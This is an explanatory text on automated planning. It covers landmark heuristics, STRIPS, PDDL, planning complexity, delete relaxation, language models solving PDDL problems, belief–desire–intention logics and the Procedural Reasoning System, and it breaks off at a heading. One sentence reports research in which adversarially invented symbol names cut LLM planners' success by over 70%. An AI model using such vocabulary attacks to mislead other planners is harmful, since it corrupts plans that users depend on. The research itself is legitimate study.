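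Road maps need a different method. In *Computing the Shortest Path*, Goldberg and Harrelson (2004) choose a few places as *landmarks* and store the distance between each landmark and every other place. If one town is 100 km from a landmark and another is 40 km from it, the two towns are at least 60 km apart. (One-way streets complicate this slightly.) The subtraction works for any pair of towns, so the program computes the landmark distances once and reuses them for every request. On road networks, this lower bound worked much better than straight-line distance.

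In *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces*, Sturtevant, Felner and colleagues tested landmarks on a map of small rooms with 206,720 positions. With an ordinary distance estimate, A\* explored an average of 21,686 positions per search. Ten landmarks reduced this to 3,440, and 125 landmarks to 760. The minimum, for a program with perfect information, was about 385. They also tested a robot arm whose goal is a location for the tip, which many joint positions satisfy. Four landmarks cut the search there about 14-fold.

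The method helped much less on the 8-puzzle. Most arrangements of a puzzle are about equally far from any given landmark, so the subtraction gives a small number and little guidance. With ten numbers stored for every arrangement, the average search fell only from 3,000 states to between 2,400 and 2,600. Sturtevant and colleagues cut this to 69 by storing the distances between all 20,160 arrangements that have the blank in the centre, which took about 200 megabytes. A complete table for one fixed target would need only 181,440 entries, less than a thousandth of the storage, and would give the exact distance to that target.

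## STRIPS and the planning languages that followed

A sliding-tile puzzle has few pieces and only a few kinds of move, so a program can store distances for it. A robot that moves things between rooms must keep track of hundreds of facts, and people may ask it for something different each time. In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was building such a robot. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers, a range-finder and a television camera that shook so much that people called the robot Shakey. It could roll through a few rooms and push large boxes.

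Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote the planner STRIPS (the STanford Research Institute Problem Solver) in 1970 and 1971. They later judged STRIPS extremely limited, but for many years most research on automatic planning used its way of describing actions.

### What an action leaves unchanged

Shakey's first planner was a theorem prover. Cordell Green, at SRI, had the program prove that some state exists in which the goal holds, and then extract the plan from the proof. In Green's system, every fact includes the name of the state in which it is true, such as "the box is at c in state 0". An action is a rule about states. For example, if the robot is at x in some state, then it is at y in the state that results from going from x to y.

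If the robot starts at a, the box is at c, and the robot goes to b, the program can derive from the rule that the robot is now at b, but not that the box is still at c. Someone has to add another rule, that an object stays where it is when the robot goes somewhere, and a similar rule for every other kind of fact that going does not affect. Seven actions and twenty kinds of fact could need as many as 140 such rules. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, a report on the robot project, called this "a prodigious set of axioms". The program also has to apply a rule for each action, so proving that an untouched box is still in place after five actions takes five steps.

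This is the *frame problem*, the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without writing it all out or proving it again after each step. Raphael stressed that the difficulty was practical. His example was a robot with 1,000 facts, six plausible actions in any situation, and tasks that take four steps. Its planner may have to consider about a thousand situations, and describing them all completely would take a million facts. SRI's new computer had under 200,000 words of core memory. But if each action changes about three facts, the planner can store the original thousand facts and about 3,000 changes.

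STRIPS handles the problem with the STRIPS assumption. Each operator has three parts:

- a *precondition*, which must follow from the current facts before the robot can act
- a *delete list* of facts that may stop being true
- an *add list* of facts that become true

When STRIPS applies an action, it carries every fact the action doesn't change over to the next state without proving that the fact still holds. It uses a theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether a precondition or the goal follows from the facts there. A separate process searches from state to state.

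The assumption can fail when an action has effects that its operator doesn't list. Suppose Box 2 sits on Box 1, and the world model records Box 2 at b. When the robot pushes Box 1 to c, both boxes move, but the operator's lists mention only Box 1, so the model still has Box 2 at b. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, solved part of this by recording which basic facts each derived fact depends on, so that the planner deletes the derived fact when it deletes a basic fact that supports it. In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and said that it took many years for anyone to make the idea precise.

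An operator's lists describe an action completely without mentioning any goal or other action. This makes it much easier to reuse the same operators for a new goal.

### One box and three places

A STRIPS problem consists of an initial world model, a set of operators and a goal formula. A small example needs only two operators, in which m and n stand for any places and k for any object.

| | goto(m, n) | push(k, m, n) |
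|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Robot at m | Robot at m, k at m |
| Delete list | Robot at m | Robot at m, k at m |
| Add list | Robot at n | Robot at n, k at n |

There are three places, a, b and c. The initial model contains three facts: the robot is at a, Box 1 is at c, and Box 1 is a box. The goal comes from Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an early note on the planner. They write "push a box to place b" as (∃u)(BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which reads "there is something that is a box and is at b". STRIPS could solve this as follows:

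1. The theorem prover tries to derive the goal from the three facts. It finds that Box 1 is a box but cannot show that Box 1 is at b. STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal.
2. STRIPS looks through the add lists for a fact that would let the proof continue. Push adds "k at n", which fits if k is Box 1 and n is b.
3. The precondition of that push becomes a subgoal: the robot and Box 1 must be at the same place, m. Box 1 is at c, so the missing fact is that the robot is at c.
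4. Goto adds "robot at n", which fits if n is c. Its precondition already holds, because the robot is at a.
5. STRIPS applies goto(a, c). It deletes "robot at a" and adds "robot at c".
6. The precondition of push(Box 1, c, b) now holds, so STRIPS applies that too. Box 1 and the robot are at b, and the theorem prover can derive the goal.

STRIPS uses the means–ends analysis of GPS, but in GPS a person had to write the table that connects differences to operators. STRIPS finds the relevant operators by comparing the missing facts with the operators' add lists, so nobody has to write advice for a new goal.

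Now suppose the user wants Box 1 at b and the robot back at a, with the same operators and initial model. The robot starts at a, so at first the only missing fact is again that Box 1 is at b, and STRIPS finds the same two steps. Those steps leave the robot at b, so when STRIPS checks the whole goal again, it finds that the robot is no longer at a and adds goto(b, a).

Fikes and Nilsson did the same thing on a larger scale. They wrote one initial model, with a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch, and seven operators. They then gave STRIPS three goals:

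| Goal | Steps in the plan | Nodes in the search tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light switch is on | 6 | 21 | 113 s |
| The three boxes are together | 4 | 9 | 66 s |
| The robot is at a given spot in another room | 5 | 12 | 123 s |

This is a fairly strong form of free substitution, because the three goals have little in common. The program spent most of its time proving theorems. The first plan was partly imaginary, since the switch was out of reach and the real robot could not climb onto a box or turn on a light.

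### Goals outside the vocabulary

A user who wants Box 1 to be open cannot write this goal, because no fact in the model mentions lids. Someone has to add a new kind of fact, OPEN(k), and an operator for opening a box, with the precondition that the robot and the box are at the same place. Thanks to the STRIPS assumption, goto and push need no changes. Green's system would also need one rule that going leaves lids as they are and another that pushing does.

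Other goals need changes to the old operators. Suppose Box 1 should end up at b after a stop at a. The model already has the box and both places, but a state records only where things are now, not where they have been. Someone has to put a new fact such as BEEN(k, n) on the add list of push. The user can then ask for a state in which Box 1 is at b and has been at a, and STRIPS can plan to push the box to a and then to b. Without this change, the closest goal the user can state is that Box 1 is at b, and the robot will push it straight there.

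### Reusing old plans

A year later, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gave STRIPS a way to save plans and reuse them for other goals. Suppose the robot is in Room 1 and has to fetch a box from Room 2. The plan is to go through Door 1 into Room 2 and push Box 1 back through Door 1 into Room 1. Saving the plan in that form would be of little use, because it works only for these rooms and this box.

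The program generalises the plan by giving every occurrence of a name its own variable, repeating the proofs of the preconditions, and making two variables equal only where a proof needs them to be. The resulting plan takes the robot from any room to an adjacent one, where it pushes a box into any room next to that one. If each name were simply replaced with one variable, the box would always have to go back to the room the robot came from, which nothing in the plan requires.

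Done carelessly, this produces plans with impossible results. If a plan pushes one box to one place and a second box to another, and the variables for the two boxes stand for the same box, the plan appears to leave that box in two places. Fikes and colleagues prevent this by adding a condition that the result of the first push still holds after the second only if the two boxes are different.

STRIPS can also reuse part of a stored plan for a different goal. In the example the three give, the robot first closes a window and turns off a light. When somebody later asks it to close a different window and lock a door, STRIPS takes the window steps from the old plan as a single operator and plans only the rest. But the stored plans reflect the goals people have already given the robot, and each extra operator gives the search one more thing to try, even for goals it does not help.

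### Goals that interfere

The plan for the light switch had two wasted steps. The robot climbed onto a box and off again before pushing it to the switch and climbing back on. To turn on the light, the robot has to be on a box and the box has to be next to the switch. STRIPS put the robot on the box first and then had to undo that step. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the detour to the program's tendency to follow one line of search a long way before trying another.

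The standard example of this difficulty is the *Sussman anomaly*, which takes its name from Gerald Sussman, who worked on a planning program at MIT in the early 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Only a block with nothing on top can move, and only one block can move at a time. Suppose a planner completes one part of the goal before it starts on the other, and goes back to repair whatever it has undone:

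| Order of work | Moves | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to the table, A onto B, A to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to the table, C to the table, A onto B, A to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Both parts at once | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The shortest plan takes a step toward "A on B", completes "B on C", and then finishes "A on B". A planner that completes one part of the goal at a time cannot find this plan, whichever part it starts with. Later planners solved the problem by alternating between steps toward different parts of a goal.

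STRIPS was prone to this partly because, as Fikes and Nilsson note, it chose operators by comparing the missing facts with the add lists and ignored the delete lists. An operator that supplied one fact could therefore remove another that the proof needed. A user can join two goals with "and" without changing the operators, but a planner that handles each goal easily may still handle the combination badly.

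### Two files and a competition

For years, planning researchers described their problems in their own notations, which made it hard to compare planners. In 1998, the committee for a planning competition published PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its chair was Drew McDermott, who had mocked the name of GPS two decades earlier. In the strict version of the language that Ghallab and colleagues define, the domain and the problem each go in their own file. This is a domain file for the robot and its box:

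```
(define (domain boxes)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types place box)
  (:predicates (at ?k - box ?p - place)
               (robot-at ?p - place))
  (:action goto
    :parameters (?m ?n - place)
    :precondition (robot-at ?m)
    :effect (and (robot-at ?n) (not (robot-at ?m))))
  (:action push
    :parameters (?k - box ?m ?n - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?k ?m) (robot-at ?m))
    :effect (and (at ?k ?n) (robot-at ?n)
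                 (not (at ?k ?m)) (not (robot-at ?m)))))
```

And this is a problem file:

```
(define (problem delivery)
  (:domain boxes)
  (:objects a b c - place box1 - box)
  (:init (robot-at a) (at box1 c))
  (:goal (at box1 b)))
```

To have the robot also return to `a`, a user changes the last line to `(:goal (and (at box1 b) (robot-at a)))` and leaves the domain file unchanged. In PDDL, a fact that stops being true appears among the effects with "not" in front of it, rather than in a separate delete list.

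The domain file also limits the form of the goals. The goal "some box is at b" needs the word "exists", which a planner has to accept only if the domain declares an optional feature. According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS part of PDDL or a small extension of it. *PDDL papers*, a list from the planning conference ICAPS, records that the version of PDDL for the 2000 planning competition left out features that nobody had used in 1998, including safety constraints. The version for the 2006 competition added conditions on the whole route, such as never being outside without the keys.

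A competition runs each planner on problems from many domains, and entrants usually submit their planners before they see the problems. This is a better test of generality than GPS had, because nobody can prepare the program for each subject by hand. The results show that planners can be general to different degrees. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 competition and gave three planners 30 minutes for each. Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline, solved 204. All three planners solved all 45 problems about lifts, but on 45 problems about collecting spanners, LAMA solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu 30.

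### How hard planning is

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem with a fixed list of yes-or-no facts has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*, even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

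Planning needs only modest memory. With n facts there are 2^n states, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2^n steps. To find out whether a plan of that length connects two states, a program can try each state as the midpoint and check whether half as many steps are enough for each half, splitting each half again in the same way. At any moment it has to remember only about one midpoint for each of n levels. With 20 facts, a few thousand bits are enough to check for a plan of a million steps, although the check would take an extremely long time.

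Bylander proved the other half of the result by showing that STRIPS operators can imitate a computer. The facts represent the contents of its memory, the operators represent its instructions, and the goal is that it has stopped with the answer "yes". A planner that could quickly solve every such problem could also quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible. The difficulty can depend entirely on the goal. With the same operators and starting state, one goal may already hold, while another may be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

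### An estimate for any goal

Much of the difficulty comes from the delete lists. If operators only ever add facts, and preconditions only require facts to be true, no step can make another impossible. A program can keep applying every usable operator until no new facts appear, and then check whether the goal is true. This is quick because it can add each fact only once.

Many planners since the 1990s have used this simpler problem to estimate distances in the real one. In this method, called *delete relaxation*, the planner ignores the delete lists and estimates how many steps the goal would then take. One common version gives every fact a number. A fact that is true now gets 0. For any other fact, the planner looks at each operator that adds it, sums the numbers for that operator's preconditions, takes the lowest sum, and adds 1. The estimate for a goal is the sum of the numbers for its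 facts.

For the robot at a and Box 1 at c, "robot at b" and "robot at c" each cost 1. "Box 1 at b" costs 2, because the push costs 1 and getting the robot to c costs another 1. The same costs give an estimate for any goal:

| Goal | Estimate | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 at b | 2 | 2 |
| Box 1 at b, robot at a | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Box 1 at b, robot at b | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |

The second estimate is too low because, without delete lists, the robot is still at a after it goes to c. The third is too high because the push brings the robot to b anyway, and the sum counts that step twice. The estimate is therefore not admissible, and a planner that relies on it may return a plan longer than necessary.

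The planner repeats the calculation in every state it considers, using only the operators and the goal. Unlike a pattern database, it needs no table for a particular target, and unlike GPS, it needs no person to rank the differences. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared the estimate with the length of the shortest plan in three domains. The rank correlation averaged 0.931, where 1 would mean that both put the problems in the same order. Their neural network, built to predict difficulty from problems in other domains, reached 0.400. All the problems had plans of at most 12 steps, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

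The estimate is weaker where deletions matter most. In the spanner problems, a worker walks down a corridor collecting spanners to tighten some nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, and the worker cannot go back. If nothing is ever deleted, one spanner can tighten every nut, so the estimate doesn't reflect the need to pick up more. This probably explains why LAMA, which relies partly on delete relaxation, did so badly on these problems. A planner can compute its estimate the same way for every goal and still be much better at achieving some goals than others.

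### Language models and PDDL

A large language model can read the same two files as a planner and write a plan directly. Corrêa and colleagues gave models the files for their 360 problems, with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced the name of every action, predicate and object with a random string and repeated the test. A symbolic planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so its score stays the same.

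| | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best model solved more problems than a competition winner, and almost the same number when the names in the problems were meaningless. It used far more computing power than the symbolic planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds.

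The drop is a rough measure of how much a model relies on knowledge that is not in the files. The domain file defines what "drive" does, but the word also lets the model use what it has learned about driving. Some of that knowledge may concern the test problems. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with scrambled names. But its score fell by seven problems in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognised, so recognition does not seem to explain its score.

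Weaker models depend more on the names. Debnath and colleagues tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 Blocks World problems, replacing more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with none replaced to 40.0% with all replaced. It never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions. Misleading names can reduce success more than meaningless ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a model to invent names that confuse other models, and these names cut planning success by over 70%.

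A language model can also write a planner instead of a plan. In *GenePlan* (2026), a model wrote programs that each solve problems from one domain. Their plans scored 0.91 on average, compared with 0.93 for the symbolic planner Fast Downward with 30 minutes per problem. A score of 1 means the plan's cost equals that of the reference plan. Removing the meaningful names from the PDDL made it much harder for the model to write a working program.

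A language model can also leave the planning to a symbolic planner and only translate a person's request into a goal, as in the household robot that turned off the faucet. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this approach for video game testing. An expert writes the domain file for a game once, and the starting state comes from the game, so only the goal has to be new for each test. They collected 90 requests, mostly from colleagues who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Exactly half could not be expressed in the domain's vocabulary.

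In a shooting game, for example, the domain could express "Eliminate bot b1" but not "jump ten times". It also could not express "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun", because it recorded each bot's health but not what had harmed it. As with the box that had to stop at a, somebody would have to change an existing action so that it left a record.

The six models handled 92% to 96% of the requests correctly, either by writing a correct goal or by replying that the request could not be expressed. With an earlier version of the instructions, they had often written goals for requests that could not be expressed. Adding examples of why a request might not fit reduced the problem, but each model still made this mistake on two to four of the 45 such requests. A planner cannot detect the mistake, because it receives a legal goal. That goal may be only the closest the vocabulary allows, and the planner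 then finds a correct plan for something the person did not ask for.

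## Belief, desire and intention as a logic: how beliefs limit goals

A planner accepts any goal written in its notation, even one that no sequence of actions can reach. Around 1990, several researchers wrote logics in which an agent cannot have a goal that it believes to be impossible. They wanted to state precisely how beliefs, goals and intentions are related, and they took their idea of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

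### What an intention adds

Many philosophers had explained an intention as some combination of beliefs and desires. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, argued that it is a separate attitude, and treated intentions as parts of plans that a person fills in over time. Suppose a woman with a bad tooth decides on Monday to have it filled on Friday at ten. The question is settled, so she does not reconsider it on Tuesday. Her intention also gives her more to work out, such as how to get there, and rules out conflicting plans, such as a meeting in another city on Friday morning. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility". Desires don't filter options this way, because she can keep wanting to be at both the meeting and the dentist even though she can't do both.

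Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, gave a reason for building intentions into programs. Reasoning takes time, and the world can change in important ways while an agent is still working out what to do. An agent that already has plans has less to work out, because it considers only the options that fit those plans.

Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), describe the same difficulty at an airport. A program that works out the order in which aircraft should land relies on wind readings, and the wind may change during the calculation. If the program recalculates after every change, it may never issue an instruction. If it never recalculates, it may keep using an order that no longer works. Rao and Georgeff store the chosen course of action as a third component beside the beliefs and the objectives, and the program reconsiders it only after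 a significant change. They make the large assumption that the program can recognise such a change instantly, although noticing what matters is much of the original problem.

### Beliefs and goals as sets of worlds

Working belief–desire–intention programs have an interpreter that chooses among stored procedures. The logics leave these out and describe only which combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions an agent can have. They use *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be and how they might develop.

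An agent's beliefs are represented by the set of worlds that it thinks might be the real one. The agent believes p, written BEL(p), if p is true in all of these worlds. If the dentist works on Fridays in some of them and not in others, the agent has no belief about whether the dentist works on Fridays. Another set of worlds represents the agent's goals, and p is a goal, written GOAL(p), if p is true in every world of that set.

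Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) defines intention in terms of beliefs and goals, and treats each possible world as a single line of events running from the past into the future. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) gives intentions their own set of worlds, and each world is a tree that branches wherever the agent can choose. This separates what the agent doesn't know from what it can choose. A patient who does not know whether the dentist works on Fridays has at least two trees, one in which he does and one in which he doesn't. If she knows that he does but has not decided whether to go, she may have one tree with two branches.

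So far nothing connects the belief worlds with the goal worlds. An agent could believe that the tooth is beyond repair and have the goal of repairing it. Axioms that link the two sets prevent this, and the theorists disagreed about which axioms to use.

### Realism and the dentist

Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be one of the belief worlds. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, writes this condition, called *realism*, as G ⊆ B. Whatever is true in all the belief worlds must then be true in all the goal worlds, which gives the formula

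BEL(p) → GOAL(p)

where the arrow means "if … then". Suppose the patient believes that her tooth will never be filled. "Never filled" is then true in all her goal worlds, and because goals must be consistent, she cannot also have the goal of getting it filled.

The formula also has the odd consequence that an agent who believes the earth is round has the goal that the earth be round. This is less strange if "goal" means only a feature shared by all the futures the agent has chosen, since the agent can choose only among futures it thinks possible. But it is a problem for the patient, who wants a filling and believes that fillings always hurt. Every belief world with a filling contains pain, and her goal worlds are all belief worlds with a filling, so the logic makes pain one of her goals.

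Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "side effect or package deal problem". It matters because expecting pain and intending it lead to different behaviour. A patient who expects pain can take a strong painkiller with her, but if she intended the pain, Bratman's filter would rule the painkiller out.

Cohen and Levesque answer that an intention requires a *persistent goal*, which is a goal that the agent believes is not yet achieved and keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If the patient hears on Wednesday about a painless drill, she drops the goal of pain but keeps the goal of the filling, so the pain was never a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she changes her mind about the drill. A patient who believes to the end that fillings hurt keeps the goal of pain as long as she keeps the goal of the filling,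 so if the filling goes ahead, her pain meets the definition of a persistent goal. According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque admit that their solution is imperfect.

### Strong and weak realism

Rao and Georgeff turn the formula round. Their axiom of *strong realism* is

GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

where α says that something is possible. An example is optional(◇f), which reads "on at least one branch, the patient eventually gets a filling". If she has that as a goal, she must believe it.

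In terms of worlds, every belief tree must have a matching goal tree, which is the same tree, possibly with some branches removed. Removing branches cannot create a new possibility, so anything possible in the goal tree is also possible in the belief tree. But the goal set may also include trees that match nothing the agent believes, which is how the logic deals with the side effect.

Suppose the patient has one belief tree with two branches. On one she gets the filling and the pain, and on the other she gets neither. She has two goal trees: the belief tree cut down to the branch with the filling and the pain, and an extra tree in which she gets the filling and feels no pain. The filling occurs in both goal trees, so it is a goal, but the pain occurs in only one, so it is not. She cannot have the goal of a painless filling either, because she does not believe that one is possible.

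Intentions relate to goals as goals relate to beliefs, with the trees pruned again. The patient can therefore intend the filling without intending the pain, even if she firmly believes that the two go together. She must believe that the filling is possible, but she need not believe that she will get it. In the slides by Wooldridge and colleagues, someone who intends something must also believe that she will succeed under normal circumstances.

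The solution covers only side effects that depend on facts about the world. In this logic an agent believes, wants and intends every logical truth, so a patient who intends to have two fillings also intends to have at least one. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this as a known weakness of most possible-worlds logics.

Strong realism also looks too strict about ignorance. If the patient is unsure whether the dentist works on Fridays, some of her belief trees contain no Friday filling at all, so she cannot have one as a goal. People often try things without knowing whether they can do them. A weaker condition, *weak realism*, allows this. An agent that wants p must merely not believe that p is impossible:

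GOAL(p) → ¬BEL(¬p)

For this it is enough that the belief worlds and the goal worlds have at least one world in common. The three conditions treat the patient's beliefs about a Friday filling as follows:

| She believes that the filling | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| will certainly happen | Must be a goal | May be a goal | May be a goal |
| will happen if she chooses | May be a goal | May be a goal | May be a goal |
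| may or may not be available | May be a goal | Cannot be a goal | May be a goal |
| is impossible | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal |

By 1995 Rao and Georgeff had counted twelve ways of relating the three sets of worlds that represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and they doubted that any single set of axioms would suit every agent.

### When a change of belief ends an intention

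Beliefs change while an agent acts, so a theory of intention also has to cover what happens to an intention when they do. Rao and Georgeff describe three *commitment strategies*. Each is an axiom under which an agent that intends p keeps the intention until some condition holds. For a *blindly committed* agent, the axiom is

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))

Here "inevitable ◇p" means that p eventually comes true on every branch, and U means "until". The other two strategies add a second way for the intention to end:

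| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | Condition after U |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that p is true | BEL(p) |
| Single-minded | It believes that p is true, or no longer believes that p is possible | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) |
| Open-minded | It believes that p is true, or no longer has p as a goal | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) |

Suppose the patient hears on Thursday that the dentist has retired and that nobody else can do the filling, and she believes it. If she is single-minded, she must drop the intention, since she can intend only what she believes possible. An open-minded patient also drops it, because under strong realism she loses the goal when she stops believing the filling is possible.

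A blindly committed patient has to keep her intention to get a filling. That intention requires her to believe the filling is possible, so she cannot accept news that it isn't. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* describes a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs that would conflict with its commitments, so its goals limit its beliefs.

Rao and Georgeff also have an axiom against putting things off forever, under which every intention eventually ends. A blind intention can end only when the agent believes it has succeeded, so the patient will inevitably come to believe that her tooth is filled. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof never uses the axiom connecting intentions with actions, so the result holds whether or not she does anything. If they also assume that her beliefs are always true, the tooth does get filled.

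Cohen and Levesque's theory has a similar flaw. Creel recounts an example by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, in which Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never concludes that Kohl won't get there, and is always right about whether he is there yet. Cohen and Levesque's assumptions then imply that Kohl will eventually reach the summit, even if neither he nor Singh tries to make it happen. Both theories focus on which attitudes fit together and cover little about what an agent is able to do. Rao and Georgeff also prove a more useful result about agents that do only what they intend and whose beliefs about the outcome persist after each action.

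Single-minded and open-minded agents differ when the facts stay the same but the agent's aims change. Suppose the filling is still available, but the patient would now rather have the tooth out. She can drop the filling if she is open-minded, but if she is single-minded she must keep intending it, and must therefore keep it as a goal, because intending something requires having it as a goal. A user who wants to replace an agent's goal at run time therefore needs an agent that is open-minded about that goal. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends, which they can change, and single-minded about means, which they do not reconsider once chosen.

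### What the axioms leave free

Beliefs and goals are distinct attitudes in all these logics. Two agents with the same beliefs can have different goals, and an agent can believe something without wanting it (except under realism, where whatever it thinks certain is also a goal). But the logics rule out some combinations of beliefs and goals. A user can enter the goal "outside, keys on the hook, door locked" into the household planner without editing its operators, and the planner returns no plan. An agent that obeyed any of the three conditions and already believed this goal was impossible could not adopt it unless its beliefs changed.

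This is a narrow limit on free substitution. The axioms do not favour any one of the goals an agent thinks it can achieve. Under weak realism, an agent can even have an impossible goal, as long as it does not know that the goal is impossible. Blind search arguably fits this description, because the program cannot tell that its target is unreachable until the queue is empty, and then it stops. Learning more can rule out goals only by showing that they are impossible. Whether a belief can also supply a motive by itself is an older dispute, in which Hume held that it cannot.

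A defender of full independence could reply that the axioms apply to goals, not to desires. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper supports this by defining goals as desires that the agent has chosen and believes it can achieve, and that are consistent with one another. A desire need not meet any of these conditions. The patient can keep wanting a painless filling that she believes nobody can give her, and she can act on that desire if a painless drill appears. On this view, beliefs affect which desires she pursues, but she can desire anything.

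I think the reply is right about people, and it fits the idea of a final goal better than the restricted notion of a goal does.

The logics give less support to the idea that desires are unconstrained. The 1991 logic has operators for beliefs, goals and intentions but none for desires, so desires are unconstrained there only because no axiom mentions them. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff include an operator for desires. They remark in a footnote that an agent may have many desires at once and that these may be incompatible. For example, an airport may want two aircraft to land a minute apart and also want to use the runway as much as possible. But the axioms they adopt on the next page require desires to be consistent, and the three kinds of realism then link the agent's beliefs to its desires instead of its goals.

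## Belief–desire–intention programs: know-how filed under goals

A program that had to prove theorems in one of these logics before every action would be of little use at an airport, because the proofs can take unlimited time. Working belief–desire–intention programs rely instead on procedures that people wrote beforehand. The best-known early program of this kind is slightly older than the logics.

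### The Procedural Reasoning System

In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they developed at SRI, the institute that had built Shakey. PRS controlled a newer robot, Flakey, which played the role of an astronaut's assistant on an imagined space station. An astronaut asks for a wrench, and on the way to get it the robot notices a warning light for one of the station's jets. It should interrupt the errand to deal with the jet, and then go back for the wrench.

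Georgeff and Lansky thought STRIPS-style planners were badly suited to this. Such a planner searches for a complete plan before acting, however urgent the situation. Much of the information it needs also becomes available only as it acts, just as a driver going to the airport finds out which lane to take only on getting there. And people are taught many of the plans they use, rather than working them out from scratch.

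PRS has five parts:

- a database of current beliefs, some from the user (which rooms are on which corridor) and some from the sensors
- a set of current goals
- a set of procedures, which Georgeff and Lansky call *knowledge areas* and later writers call a plan library
- a stack of the procedures under way, which serve as the intentions
- an interpreter that runs the other four

Each procedure has an invocation condition, which specifies when it is useful, and a body, which is mostly a network of subgoals. The procedure for going to somebody's office has subgoals for planning a route, leaving the room and following the route. Other procedures cover leaving a room, and the interpreter looks for one only when the robot reaches that step. The robot can therefore set off before the details are settled.

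PRS can express more kinds of goal than a goal test can. A user can ask for a fact to be true at the end or to stay true throughout, so "never be outside without the keys" is a valid goal. But the robot can act on a goal only if some procedure's invocation condition matches it.

Facts alone trigger some procedures. For example, when an obstacle appears, one procedure makes the robot veer, whatever its current goal. Georgeff and Lansky say that a goal such as "avoid obstacles" or "remain safe" is implicit in these procedures. Because that goal is not in the list of goals, a user who wanted the robot to push through a pile of boxes would have to edit the procedure.

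In the trials, Flakey planned a route, left its room, followed several hallways and stopped when something blocked its path. When a person at a keyboard simulated the jet fault, the robot interrupted its task to diagnose the fault, following procedures that NASA used for the space shuttle. The trials didn't compare Flakey with another system, so they show that the design can work but not how much better it is than replanning.

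### The interpreter's cycle

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff give a general version of the interpreter, which repeats seven steps:

1. Read the queue of events, such as a new goal or a sensor report, and list the options for responding.
2. Choose some of the options.
3. Add them to the intentions.
4. Carry out the next action of an intention, if one is due.
5. Collect new events from outside.
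6. Drop the desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop the ones that have become impossible.

The last step corresponds to the axioms that forbid goals the agent believes to be impossible. In its pure form, however, the cycle needs an agent that believes everything its beliefs imply, and no computer can work that out in general. Rao and Georgeff's practical version stores only simple facts about the present as beliefs, such as "the door is locked", and not rules such as "anyone outside a locked door without keys is locked out". It stores knowledge of how to achieve things in the plans.

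PRS does not make a program follow Bratman's theory either. In the panel discussion *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Martha Pollack, who had written with Bratman on plans and limited reasoning, points out that the designer of each application decides how beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another.

### Landing aircraft at Sydney

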